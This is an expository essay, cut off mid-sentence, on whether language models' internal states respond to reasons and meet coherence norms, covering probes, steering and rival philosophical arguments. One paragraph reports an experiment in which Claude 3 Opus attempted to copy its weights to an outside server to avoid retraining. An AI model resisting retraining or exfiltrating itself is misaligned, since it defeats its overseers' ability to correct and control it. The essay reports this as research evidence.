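# Whether Language Models' Internal States Respond to Reasons and Can Be Judged for Coherence

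## Reasons, causes and coherence, and how a model's internal states are read

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. When asked which country Oslo is in, a chatbot answers Norway. An engineer could explain the causes of this answer. The program turned the question into numbers, multiplied and added them many times, and calculated that "Norway" was by far the most likely next word, because training had adjusted the program's internal settings to give that result. If a schoolteacher gave the same answer, most people would say she did so because she believes that Oslo is in Norway, and that she believes it because she has seen it on maps, which is a good reason to believe it.

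Philosophers and AI researchers agree that the engineer's explanation fits the model, but they disagree about whether the teacher's kind of explanation could fit it too. That depends on whether some of the internal states that cause the model's answer are also beliefs, which respond to reasons and which someone could fault for contradicting one another. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a practical reason for asking. People predict and explain each other's behaviour by appealing to beliefs and desires. If a model's intelligent behaviour comes from a quite different mechanism, this method may fail, and predicting the model's behaviour or making it safe becomes a different sort of problem.

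### Reasons and causes

A reason, as the term is used here, is a consideration that counts in favour of believing or doing something, whereas a cause merely brings the belief or act about. A blow to the head might cause someone to believe that Oslo is in Sweden, but it would not be a reason to believe it. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave a well-known image of this distinction when he wrote that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people ask for and give justifications. He distinguished this from describing the state as a scientist would.

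Explaining a model's output by the arithmetic that caused it does not show that there is nothing left for a belief to explain, because reasons may themselves be causes. In the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers held that a person's reasons could not be causes of anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the debate, credits Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons and Causes" with demolishing that consensus.

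Davidson's argument starts from the difference between having a reason to do something and doing it for that reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* illustrates this with someone who turns on the television. Her favourite show is on, which gives her a reason to do so, but she does it because she is lonely and wants company. Either would make the act reasonable, so its being reasonable doesn't settle which one explains it. Davidson answers that her loneliness caused the act and her wish to see the show did not. He concludes that a reason must be among an act's causes to explain it.

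He added that one event can have several descriptions, and that an explanation depends on which description it uses. "Jack's walking in the room" and "Jack's stomping in the room" may describe the same event, but only the second description explains why Jill woke up. Similarly, an engineer could describe a state as a list of numbers while someone else correctly describes the same state as the belief that Oslo is in Norway. This removes an objection to attributing beliefs to models, but it gives no reason to think that any model has them.

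The television case is also a warning that a good reason for an answer may have had no effect on it. Suppose a user pastes an atlas entry on Oslo into the conversation and the model then answers "Norway". The entry supports the answer, but the model might have given the same answer without it.

### Responding to reasons

The usual definition of reasons-responsiveness comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility, which *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) quotes and extends. It requires the mechanism that produces a person's action, such as her ordinary deliberation, to be both receptive and reactive to reasons. The mechanism is receptive if, across a range of situations, the person recognises reasons in a pattern that an outsider who knew her values and beliefs could understand. It is reactive if, in at least one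 possible situation where she has sufficient reason to act differently, the same mechanism leads her to do so.

Receptivity requires a pattern of recognizing reasons, because a single success is weak evidence that someone understands them. Coates and Swenson imagine Eric, who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but would see no such reason in a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000. He reaches the right verdict at one price without understanding why the price matters. Reactivity requires much less, only one situation in which the person would act on a reason to do otherwise. Marcia, who is depressed, fails to collect a friend from the airport although she knows she promised to. She still counts as reactive because she would have left her flat if it had caught fire, or if someone credible had offered her a million dollars. Some critics think this requirement is too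 weak and want more than one such situation.

The definition can be extended from actions to beliefs. A state is reasons-responsive if it changes when the reasons for it change, in the direction those reasons support, and stays the same when only irrelevant things change.

A thermostat reacts to an input but does not respond to reasons. It reliably turns the heating on when its sensor reads below 19 degrees, even if there is a good reason to leave the heating off. The house may be about to stand empty for a month, or someone may have moved the sensor into a draught, so that its reading no longer reflects the room's temperature. An engineer could add a second sensor to detect whether anyone is home, but the device would then react to two inputs without treating either as evidence for anything.

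On Sellars's account, inference is missing. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, reads Sellars as dividing observation into two abilities. One is a reliable disposition to respond differently to different stimuli, which people share with thermostats, land mines and even lumps of iron, which rust in some surroundings and not in others. The other is the ability to take part in what Sellars called the game of giving and asking for reasons. A parrot could learn to squawk "That's red" exactly when a human observer would say it. But the parrot does not treat "red" as following from "scarlet", implying "coloured" or ruling out "green", so on this account it has not claimed anything. A model that only ever produced "Norway" after "Oslo is in" would be in the parrot's position. To claim that Oslo is in Norway, it would need some state that also supported "Oslo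 is in Europe", ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden", and gave way to strong contrary evidence.

Responding to reasons does not require reasoning well all the time. In *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, an interview by Mölder (2025), the philosopher Emma Borg holds that adult humans are generally reasons-responsive, "not always, and not always properly". She would count using a rule of thumb based on only a little evidence as a way of responding to reasons, and perhaps a perfectly rational one, but a habit that uses no evidence lies outside the space of reasons.

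### Coherence

People also criticise beliefs for failing to fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Each belief might be sensible on its own, but the three are inconsistent. Philosophers call this a failure of structural rationality, and contrast it with failures of substantive rationality, such as believing in astrology despite the evidence against it.

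A coherence norm is a requirement on how beliefs held at the same time should fit together. The simplest one for full belief, where a person either believes a claim or does not, forbids believing both *p* and its negation ¬*p*. It is less settled whether coherence also requires people to believe what follows from their beliefs. Someone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, seems to have made a mistake if she does not believe *q*. But every belief has endless consequences, and many philosophers, following Gilbert Harman, deny that rationality requires people to clutter their minds with them.

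Judging coherence takes less information than judging responses to reasons. In the encyclopedia's example, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree, without knowing anything about his evidence, that he should not hold both. This helps people who study language models, because it is hard to say what a model's evidence is but comparatively easy to ask it about *p* and then about ¬*p*.

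Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is the strength of a belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. It differs from a belief about chances: as Hofweber and colleagues point out, believing with 99 per cent credence that Paris is in France is not the same as believing that there is a 99 per cent chance of Paris being in France. The view that credences ought to obey the rules of probability goes by the name of probabilism. Writing cr(*p*) for the credence in *p*, the basic rules are:

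- cr(*p*) is never less than 0.
- If *p* is a logical truth, cr(*p*) = 1.
- If *p* and *q* cannot both be true, cr(*p* or *q*) = cr(*p*) + cr(*q*).

A claim and its negation cannot both be true, and "*p* or ¬*p*" is a logical truth, so their credences must sum to 1. The rule for negation is therefore cr(¬*p*) = 1 − cr(*p*). A credence of 0.9 that Oslo is in Norway and of 0.3 that it is not would break this rule. The third rule also implies that a conjunction can never deserve more credence than either of its parts, because *p* is true either with *q* or without it, and so cr(*p*) = cr(*p* and *q*) + cr(*p* and ¬*q*).

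These rules govern credences held at one time. The usual proposal for belief revision, the changing of beliefs as evidence comes and goes, is Bayesian. Before a person learns some evidence *e*, her credence in *p* supposing *e* is cr(*p* | *e*) = cr(*p* and *e*) / cr(*e*), provided that cr(*e*) is above 0. When she learns *e* and nothing else, she should adopt that number as her new credence in *p*.

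Philosophers disagree about whether coherence is a separate demand or a by-product of responding to reasons. Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, argues that there is in general no reason to comply with rational requirements as such. He thinks people feel pressure to comply because of their beliefs about what they have reason to believe or do. Benjamin Kiesewetter holds that incoherence is just a guaranteed failure to respond to reasons. Evidence can never sufficiently support both *p* and ¬*p*, so a person who believes both must have at least one belief that her evidence does not support.

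One objection to the guarantee uses credences. Suppose the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in *p*, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 in ¬*p*. Someone with credences of 0.61 in *p* and 0.4 in ¬*p* has two credences that her evidence permits, yet they add up to 1.01. If this case is possible, attitudes can be incoherent together even when none of them goes against the reasons. Defenders of the reduction can reply that evidence never leaves that much latitude.

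Alex Worsnip takes cases like this to show that coherence is a separate kind of rationality. Way (2022) reviews Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together* in an article of the same name. On Worsnip's account, as Way describes it, attitudes are incoherent when it is in their nature that anyone fully aware of holding them together would be disposed to revise at least one. Way suggests a compromise, on which the incoherence of two beliefs is itself a reason against holding both.

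If coherence norms derive wholly from norms of responding to reasons, then a language model that cannot respond to reasons cannot be faulted for incoherence either, however often it contradicts itself. If Worsnip is right, incoherence and failure to respond to reasons are at least separate charges, and a critic would have to argue for each.

### Three questions about a model

Suppose a model says that Oslo is in Norway and denies it a few lines later. Hofweber and colleagues divide the question of whether the model is irrational into three: whether it has internal states of the right kind, such as beliefs; whether coherence norms apply to those states; and whether the states meet the norms. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the norms apply to her and she fails to meet them. A toaster is arational, meaning that norms of rationality do not apply to it. A model could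 give contradictory answers in either case, so counting contradictions is not enough to show whether it is irrational or arational.

They also set aside a weaker sense of "rational", which applies to any system that does what it is supposed to do, such as a working toaster. The standard at issue here concerns the internal states that produce the behaviour, and whether they produce it in the proper way. Hofweber and colleagues think that some models meet this standard and others don't, depending on whether they were trained for truthfulness.

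### Reading and changing internal states

To look for such states, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the standard design. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's list with information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the list for "it" comes to reflect that "it" means the class. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. These probabilities measure how likely each token is to follow in a text, so they are not yet credences, which measure the strength of belief in a whole claim.

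A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text, and they differ from one text to the next. Its weights, the settings that determine how each layer transforms its input, stay fixed after training, and anything the model itself retains from one conversation to another must be stored in them.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token across an enormous collection of text and code. A pre-trained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good replies, and usually also on human rankings that favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

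A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, they run the model on many sentences they know to be true or false and record the activations at a chosen layer. They fit the classifier to part of this data and test it on sentences it has not seen. In the common linear form, the probe takes the list of activations *h* and computes *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. A high result means "true" and a low one means "false". Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of possible activations. A direction along which true and false sentences separate is called a truth direction, though some papers call it a belief direction or a factuality dimension.

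A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Hofweber and colleagues remark that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife although the snow knows nothing about it, and a probe might read a model the way a tracker reads the snow. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they change the activations *h* along a chosen direction while the model is running, for instance by replacing *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* sets the size of the change, and then observe the effect on the output. They can also erase a piece of information and check whether the model performs worse.

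Millière and Buckner report clear results of this kind outside the study of truth. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Other researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A linear probe could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, and when researchers altered the activations to "flip" one square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board.

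Interventions can also help to show that a state is mistaken, which matters because a belief must be capable of being false. When a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, researchers can check whether a probe classifies the activations as plural, shift them towards singular while leaving other information alone, and see whether the model then produces the correct verb. If it does, Millière and Buckner regard this as evidence, though not proof, that the model had misrepresented the subject. They add that the experiment presupposes a theory of what the state is supposed to represent. Without one, researchers can identify the state as a cause of the wrong verb but have no basis for saying that the state itself is in error. Whether a state that passes such tests is a belief is a separate question, for which philosophers have proposed stricter criteria.

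Steering can show that an internal state affects a model's answer, but it can't show whether evidence for or against a claim would change that state. When researchers push an activation along a truth direction, they cause the model's answer to change without giving the model a reason to change it. To test whether the state responds to reasons, they have to leave the activations alone, change the evidence in the text, and check whether the probe's reading changes with it.

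## The view that language models do not respond to reasons

Some philosophers think they can answer this question without an experiment. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, start from the claim that ChatGPT would respond wrongly to its evidence, and conclude that it has no thoughts at all. Their "argument from rationality" runs as follows:

- Evidence premise: if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
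- Rationality premise: if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are by nature rational.
- Conclusion: ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid, because if ChatGPT thought, it would be both rational and not rational, which is impossible. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject one of the premises.

### What counts as a model's evidence

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) sets out the definitions behind Stoljar and Zhang's argument. A thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with. According to the paper, Stoljar and Zhang think ChatGPT's inferences would be incorrect because they would start from beliefs about words, even when their conclusions were about other things. Training gives a model information about which words tend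 to follow which, so any beliefs it formed as a result would be about words, for example that "Norway" usually comes after "Oslo is in". But the belief that Oslo is in Norway is about a city and a country, and a pattern in English text does not by itself support it.

Shanahan (2022) made a similar point in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He argued that someone who asks a bare language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of written text.

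Perhaps the model's conclusions are about words too, such as the conclusion that "Norway" will come next. Stoljar and Zhang accept that inferences like this could be correct, but think this matters little because the model would be reasoning only about words. But by their own definition, a system that mostly reasons correctly about words is rational, so the evidence premise would be false of it. They could still conclude that ChatGPT never thinks about Oslo, but they could not conclude from this that it doesn't think at all.

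It is also unclear whether the model's evidence should be described as word statistics. People learn most of their geography from text too. A schoolteacher who looks up Oslo in an atlas sees ink on paper, but because she understands the words, her evidence is the information they convey. Whether training text can give a model evidence about the world depends on whether the model's states represent anything besides words, which is part of the dispute between the two sides.

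The prompt might also count as the model's evidence. If a user pastes in an atlas entry, the model has information it may not have had before. On this view, the evidence premise becomes a claim about whether a model's answers follow what the prompt supports, which researchers can test by changing the prompt.

A model may also get evidence from the world more directly. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a simple chatbot cannot look inside a pot and report whether it is full of water. But he adds that some systems can retrieve web pages or run code. A model that runs a program and gets an error message has evidence about that program. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that the message is only more words. But a fault in the program caused those words, so they are evidence of the fault, much as a thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature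 that caused it.

Stoljar and Zhang wrote about the ChatGPT of 2024. The evidence premise concerns what a model's beliefs are based on, not how many are false, so the fact that later models make fewer mistakes does not alone refute it. The growing number of models that search, run code and change course based on the results is a bigger problem for the premise.

### How rational a thinker has to be

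The rationality premise can't require perfection, because people often reason badly. Stoljar and Zhang present it as true for the most part, not as a necessary truth. In support, they imagine a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence. They say it would be better to assume that it doesn't think than that it thinks and is thoroughly irrational.

This example doesn't give the argument enough support. It concerns a system that is never right, but their definition also counts a system as not rational if it is wrong half the time. A system that reasoned correctly in a third of cases would fail the definition, yet most people would still call it a thinker, though a poor one. So the argument works only if ChatGPT always or almost always fails. It would always fail if every inference went from words to the world, but not if it often drew the right conclusions from a document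 in its prompt.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the rationality premise even for a system that is completely irrational. They argue that a system is irrational only if it makes incorrect inferences, that an incorrect inference is still an inference, and that inferring is thinking, so anything irrational thinks. For example, a maths teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework does not conclude that the student made no inference.

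They say the same holds on very different theories of inference. If inferring means following a rule built into the mind, the rule could be a bad one, such as one for concluding "it rained" from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet". On Cameron Buckner's less demanding theory, an animal can infer by judging that a situation resembles earlier ones. He describes lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes can't kick. Gottlieb and colleagues add a lioness who makes a bad inference because she misjudges the depth of the sand, and she gets kicked in the head.

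This shows that there could be irrational thinkers. Stoljar and Zhang can accept that, because they never claimed that thinkers must be rational. They claim that something that always fails is better described as not a thinker. The homework example does not quite answer that claim, since the teacher recognises the bad inference as an inference partly because the student gets other problems right.

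### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues think that if language models have minds at all, those minds are probably arational rather than irrational, because they move from one thought to another only by association.

A transition between thoughts is associative if one thought activates the other through a stored link, with no rule or other mental process in between. Someone who hears "Paris" and thinks of France has made an associative transition. In an inferential transition, a person typically moves from one belief to a second that the first supports, as when she concludes from last night's rain that the ground is wet.

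The difference shows when someone tries to change the transition. Gottlieb and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in which a person vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and from then on its smell makes her feel sick. She later learns that poison in the fish, not the lutefisk itself, made her ill, but the smell still makes her feel sick. Repeatedly smelling lutefisk without falling ill could weaken the link (extinction), and so could pairing the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning), but an argument will not. By contrast, if a neighbour tells the person who thinks the ground is wet that a tarpaulin covered it all night, she can drop her conclusion at once.

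Gottlieb and colleagues turn this into a test. A transition is probably associative if extinction and counterconditioning can change it directly but reasons cannot. The word "directly" excludes interventions such as brain surgery, which would disrupt both associations and inferences.

Gottlieb and colleagues then consider ways of changing a trained model. Suppose a model has learned only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and so follows "sleep" with "furiously". If developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", the link will weaken and the model may write "peacefully" instead. They classify this as extinction. If a model tells users "that's a stupid question" and human raters give such replies low scores, fine-tuning will make the replies rarer, which they classify as counterconditioning. Developers can also raise the model's temperature,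 a setting that makes its choice of words more random. This does not target any particular transition, so they exclude it, as they do brain surgery.

Conversation is the hardest case for Gottlieb and colleagues' view. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and then gives 4, a model will answer 9. They grant that this looks like learning, and not much like associative learning, but they deny that the model is responding to reasons. On their account, a consideration can be someone's own reason only if she believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are lasting states stored in its weights, which do not change during a conversation. A user who types "Baltimore is not in Texas" gives the model a good reason to stop thinking that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, but the model cannot come to believe what the user typed, so it cannot change its answer for that reason.

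A model whose weights are fixed may still be able to form new beliefs. People often reason from things they have only just noticed and will forget within a minute. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, as well as standing beliefs, and a model could hold a passing judgement in its activations, as Othello-GPT held the state of the board. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) accordingly attributes a model's beliefs to the single running conversation, in which the model carries information forward from one word to the next.

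A model can learn associations from a prompt while its weights stay fixed. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which models learned associations from repetition within a prompt and reached 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. Fixed weights alone therefore do not show that a prompt cannot supply a premise.

A better way to tell association from inference is to see how many answers one piece of evidence changes. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and models a game with four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq". The player answers "left" or "right" to each word and wins money only for a correct answer. Then, without warning, every correct answer reverses. A player who has learned a separate response to each word must relearn them one at a time. But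 a player who realises after one mistake that the rule has changed can reverse the answers to the other words before they come up again.

Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on the trial after the first mistake was significantly above chance. In these sessions, people recovered to over 90 per cent accuracy and models to about 80 per cent. The recovery proves little by itself, because Zeng and Wang used it to select the sessions. The frequency of such sessions is more informative. They were less common in models than in people, but among models with publicly available weights they became more common as model size increased (a correlation of 0.83), a pattern that lucky guessing would not produce. The activations in these sessions also tended to represent the current rule separately from the word on display. When Zeng and Wang trained models' higher layers towards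 this separation, sessions showing inference became 2.7 times as common.

Extinction poorly describes a model that changes its answer to "teq" after a mistake about "baf". Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that earlier reversals in the game had taught the model to associate an unexpected zero with switching every answer. An experimenter could check this by telling the model that the zero came from a fault in the payment system. A model that had only learned the association would probably switch anyway, but one that had been inferring a rule change from the zero should keep its old answers, because the zero would no longer be evidence of a change.

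### The argument from mechanism

A broader argument would make these tests unnecessary. On this view, matrix arithmetic or next-token prediction explains everything a model does, leaving nothing for reasons to explain. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a mapping from inputs to probable outputs fully characterises how a model operates, and that reasons therefore do not guide what it writes. He extends this to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model may produce several candidate explanations and select the most common or most consistent one, but Keshet says it does not recognise any of them as a reason.

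Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, bases a similar argument on training. Developers train chatbots to maximise a single score that combines accuracy, politeness and everything else the raters care about. In Sarma's view, a system that responds to norms must treat some acts as forbidden, however much it would gain from them, and must stop when it is about to commit one. A pilot whose instruments contradict each other stops trusting them, while an autopilot carries on optimising. Sarma concludes that a system that only maximises a score can never respond to norms.

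Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that a mechanical explanation makes talk of beliefs unnecessary only if it is incompatible with the explanation in terms of beliefs and is the better of the two.

They doubt that arithmetic and beliefs usually compete as explanations of what a model does. Neurons explain what people do, but most people do not conclude that beliefs explain nothing. This fits Davidson's point that one event can have several correct descriptions. Anyone who thinks that arithmetic rules out beliefs in a model has to explain why neurons do not rule them out in a person. Training on next-token prediction does not show that a model cannot reason, either. To predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to solve a small logic problem, and it might learn to do this by reasoning.

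Even if the explanations did compete, Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the mechanical one would be better. The mechanical explanation is simpler because it does not mention beliefs, but simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. "It was predicting the next token" fits whatever the model writes, so it does not help predict what the model will write. Suppose a model passes a test about a character who doesn't know that someone has moved her marble, and a researcher explains this by saying that the model can track what other people believe. That explanation predicts that the model will pass other tests of the same ability, and it could turn out to be wrong.

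They accept that some arguments of this kind may succeed. Training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains why a model can describe experiences, and that explanation competes with the claim that the model has them. Belief is different, because on some theories having a belief requires only an internal state with the right content and effects.

Keshet and Sarma argue for more than the claim that models do arithmetic, but neither shows that models do not respond to reasons. Keshet grants that a physical process can have thoughts that are really about things, so computation alone cannot rule them out. He also relies on the claim that a model trained on text has no contact with what the words refer to, but that is again a dispute about what evidence a model has. The maximising that Sarma describes happens during training. When the trained model runs, it applies its weights without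 calculating a score, and having been trained to score highly does not settle what sort of process the weights now carry out. Sarma's standard is also a strange one for belief, because someone who responds well to evidence constantly trades one consideration against another and lowers her credence a little when a little evidence counts against a claim.

The reply from Grzankowski and colleagues answers an objection but does not show that any model responds to reasons. They note that the arithmetic is compatible with both a general ability to reason and superficial pattern matching. They discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even in versions stating that the mother had died or that the surgeon was a man, although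 either fact rules it out.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare this failure to a mistake people make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. Nobody concludes that these people cannot reason. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that such a failure does not prove that a model never responds to reasons. The failure still shows that a familiar pattern determined the answer on that occasion, rather than the facts in the prompt.

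### The claim that models already respond to reasons

Other writers hold that some models do respond to reasons. Betz and Richardson made an early claim that models trained on specially designed artificial texts could rationally revise their degrees of belief in response to new evidence. In a November 2026 paper proposing a social contract between humans and AI systems, Sekatskaya argues that current chatbots already show weak reasons-responsiveness. An agent meets this version of Fischer and Ravizza's standard if it would recognise and act on a reason to do otherwise in at least one situation.

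Sekatskaya's main evidence is the way models handle conflicting instructions. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often clash. She compares a model to someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel and wants an opinion. No fixed rule gives the right mixture of honesty and kindness, so she thinks a model can manage such cases only by keeping track of what the user wants and why. She adds that models set themselves subgoals and stay consistent over a long conversation.

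She also cites a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on the model Claude 3 Opus. In one version, the model tried to copy its own weights to an outside server in 35 to 80 per cent of cases when it had the chance, compared with 0.5 per cent when it had no information about a new training objective. Its written reasoning included the statement that retraining could alter its values. The comparison is better evidence than the behaviour alone, because it shows that information which gave the model a reason to act also greatly affected what it did. An association between threats of retraining and stories about machines that escape could still explain the result.

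Weak reasons-responsiveness is also a low standard. Eric, with his odd view of Super Bowl ticket prices, might well meet it, and he fails only if the standard also requires an intelligible pattern. To test whether a model shows such a pattern, a researcher could ask it to review the friend's novel many times, changing one detail each time. Its review should become blunter if the friend is about to pay to print 5,000 copies, and stay the same if the friend has only changed the font.

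## The view that coherence norms apply to models trained to be truthful

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether coherence norms apply to a model depends on what it was trained for. They argue for this directly, without trying to show that models respond to reasons. On their view, a model trained only to predict text is arational, like a toaster, however often it contradicts itself. A model also trained to tell the truth is subject to the same coherence norms as a person, so it can be faulted for contradicting itself.

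### Truth as the standard of belief

The argument starts from what makes a belief correct. Someone who believes that Oslo is in Sweden is mistaken, but a novelist who imagines it there is not, nor is a debater who supposes it for the sake of argument. The philosopher Bernard Williams described this difference in 1973 by saying that beliefs aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues take this to mean that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, even if many beliefs fail to meet it.

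A model might therefore represent Oslo as being in Norway without believing it. Hofweber and colleagues grant that models have representational states, but argue that a state in a pre-trained model is correct if it helps the model predict text. If a thriller puts Oslo in Sweden, a state that leads the model to expect "Sweden" is correct, although it is false of the real city. Most writing about Oslo is accurate, so the model's states may usually be true, but their correctness doesn't depend on their truth. The same applies if the states form a detailed world model, because its function would still be to predict text.

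Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give grounds for doubting this step. They compare training to natural selection, since training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error much as evolution keeps the traits that help an animal survive. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. These states evolved because toads that had them caught more flies. Their function is to track such objects, even though evolution selects for survival. Similarly, a model that tracks some physics will better predict a physics textbook, so training on prediction could select for states that track the world.

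If so, some states of a pre-trained model might be supposed to be true after all, as a means to predicting text. Hofweber and colleagues could point to the thriller, where training favours the false answer. But a model might handle the thriller with two states, one for where Oslo is and one for where this novelist has put it, and only the second would need to depart from the truth. We would need experiments to find out whether pre-trained models have separate states like these, since the fact that developers trained them to predict text does not settle it.

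Drawing on the literature on norms of belief, the philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that if there is a norm of belief, even one that is trivially part of the concept, then language models cannot have beliefs, given their structure. That would rule out beliefs in fine-tuned models too. Much of the disagreement depends on what it takes for a norm to govern a state. Hofweber and colleagues think it is enough for the state to have the right function. A stricter view would also require the believer to be able to recognise the norm and be guided by it. Other philosophers deny that belief has any norm. They would reject the argument's first step, but would then lack its reason for denying that pre-trained models have beliefs.

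### How training could make truth the standard

Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways in which a model's states could come to have the function of being true. The most common is fine-tuning, in which developers reward truthful answers and the model acquires the function of producing truthful text. If the model has representational states that cause its text in the right way, those states can also acquire the function of being true.

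Another way is to ground the model in perception, for example by connecting it to a camera that shows its surroundings. Its states could then respond to what is there, as people's beliefs respond to what they see. Training on pictures from comic books would not be enough, because those pictures have no suitable connection to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that fine-tuning on human feedback can give a model's states the causal history they need to be about the world, and that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Their argument is about whether the states have meaning at all, which Hofweber and colleagues grant.

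Developers could also pre-train a model on text that they selected for being true. The selection has to be deliberate, because text that merely happens to be true would not give the model's states the function of being true. Two developers could train identical models on the same encyclopedia, one because the articles are accurate and the other because they are free to download. The models could end up with the same weights and give the same answers, yet, oddly, only the first would be a candidate for having beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues wanted to know whether models have beliefs partly because beliefs help people predict behaviour, but this difference could not help anyone predict how either model would behave.

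Fine-tuning raises a more serious problem, because human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If most raters think that people use only ten per cent of their brains, a model that agrees with them will score better than one that corrects them. Hofweber and colleagues accept that the connection to truth may not be close enough, and they leave open what is required. But they point out that a camera also connects a model only to how things look. They add that philosophers have long asked whether perception connects people to the world or only to its appearances, so requiring a direct connection might disqualify people as well as models.

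This reply answers the worry that feedback is indirect, but not the worry that it rewards shared mistakes. A person who misjudges the edge of a cliff may fall off it, whatever anyone else believes. But raters who all share a mistake won't penalize a model for repeating it, and they would score it lower for correcting them. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, the toad's visual states represent small, dark, moving objects because they evolved to respond to such objects. By the same reasoning, feedback might give a model's states the function of tracking what raters will accept, which usually but not always matches the truth.

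The objection is weaker when the score does not depend on anyone's opinion. For instance, developers also train models to write programs that must pass automatic tests, and a program that doesn't work will fail even if every rater expected it to succeed. This kind of training is more closely tied to truth, but only for claims that a computer can check.

### From truth to consistency

Once truth is the standard for a model's beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues can explain why the model ought to be consistent. Oslo cannot be both in Norway and not in Norway, so a model that believes both must have a false belief.

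Defenders of this view consider the objection that a model learns from text full of contradictions, so it has no reason to be consistent. They accept this for a pre-trained model, which is only supposed to capture the text. They argue that people are different because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions. Two witnesses may disagree about the colour of a car, but the car was not both entirely red and entirely blue. A model trained to be truthful is also supposed to represent the world, even if it learned about it from contradictory text.

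The preface paradox suggests that aiming at truth does not rule out every inconsistency. In the paradox, a historian writes a book of a thousand claims, each of which she has checked and believes. She also knows that long books nearly always contain errors, so she believes that at least one of her claims is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but giving up a thousand well-supported beliefs to avoid one error would be a poor way to pursue the truth. If a model has beliefs, it probably has many, which would put it in the same position as the historian.

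The puzzle disappears if we describe the historian's beliefs as credences. If she has a credence of 0.99 in each claim and treats the claims as independent, her credence that all thousand are true should be less than one in 20,000. She can be confident of every claim and almost certain that the book contains a mistake without breaking any rule of probability. But to apply these rules to a model, we first have to specify what its credences are.

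### A credence from "yes" and "no"

A model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, whereas a credence concerns a whole claim. Hofweber and colleagues link the two with their Minimal Assent Connection (MAC), which derives a model's credence in *p* from the probabilities it assigns to different answers to the question "Is it the case that *p*?"

Suppose the question is whether Oslo is in Norway. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, and gives 0.10 in total to other ways of agreeing, such as "sure" and "indeed". It gives 0.20 to ways of disagreeing, and the remaining 0.20 to replies that do neither, such as refusing to discuss the matter. Using the probability of "yes" as the credence would give 0.50, which leaves out the other ways of agreeing. Adding these gives 0.60, but that is still too low, because a refusal does not count against the claim. MAC therefore compares agreement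 only with disagreement:

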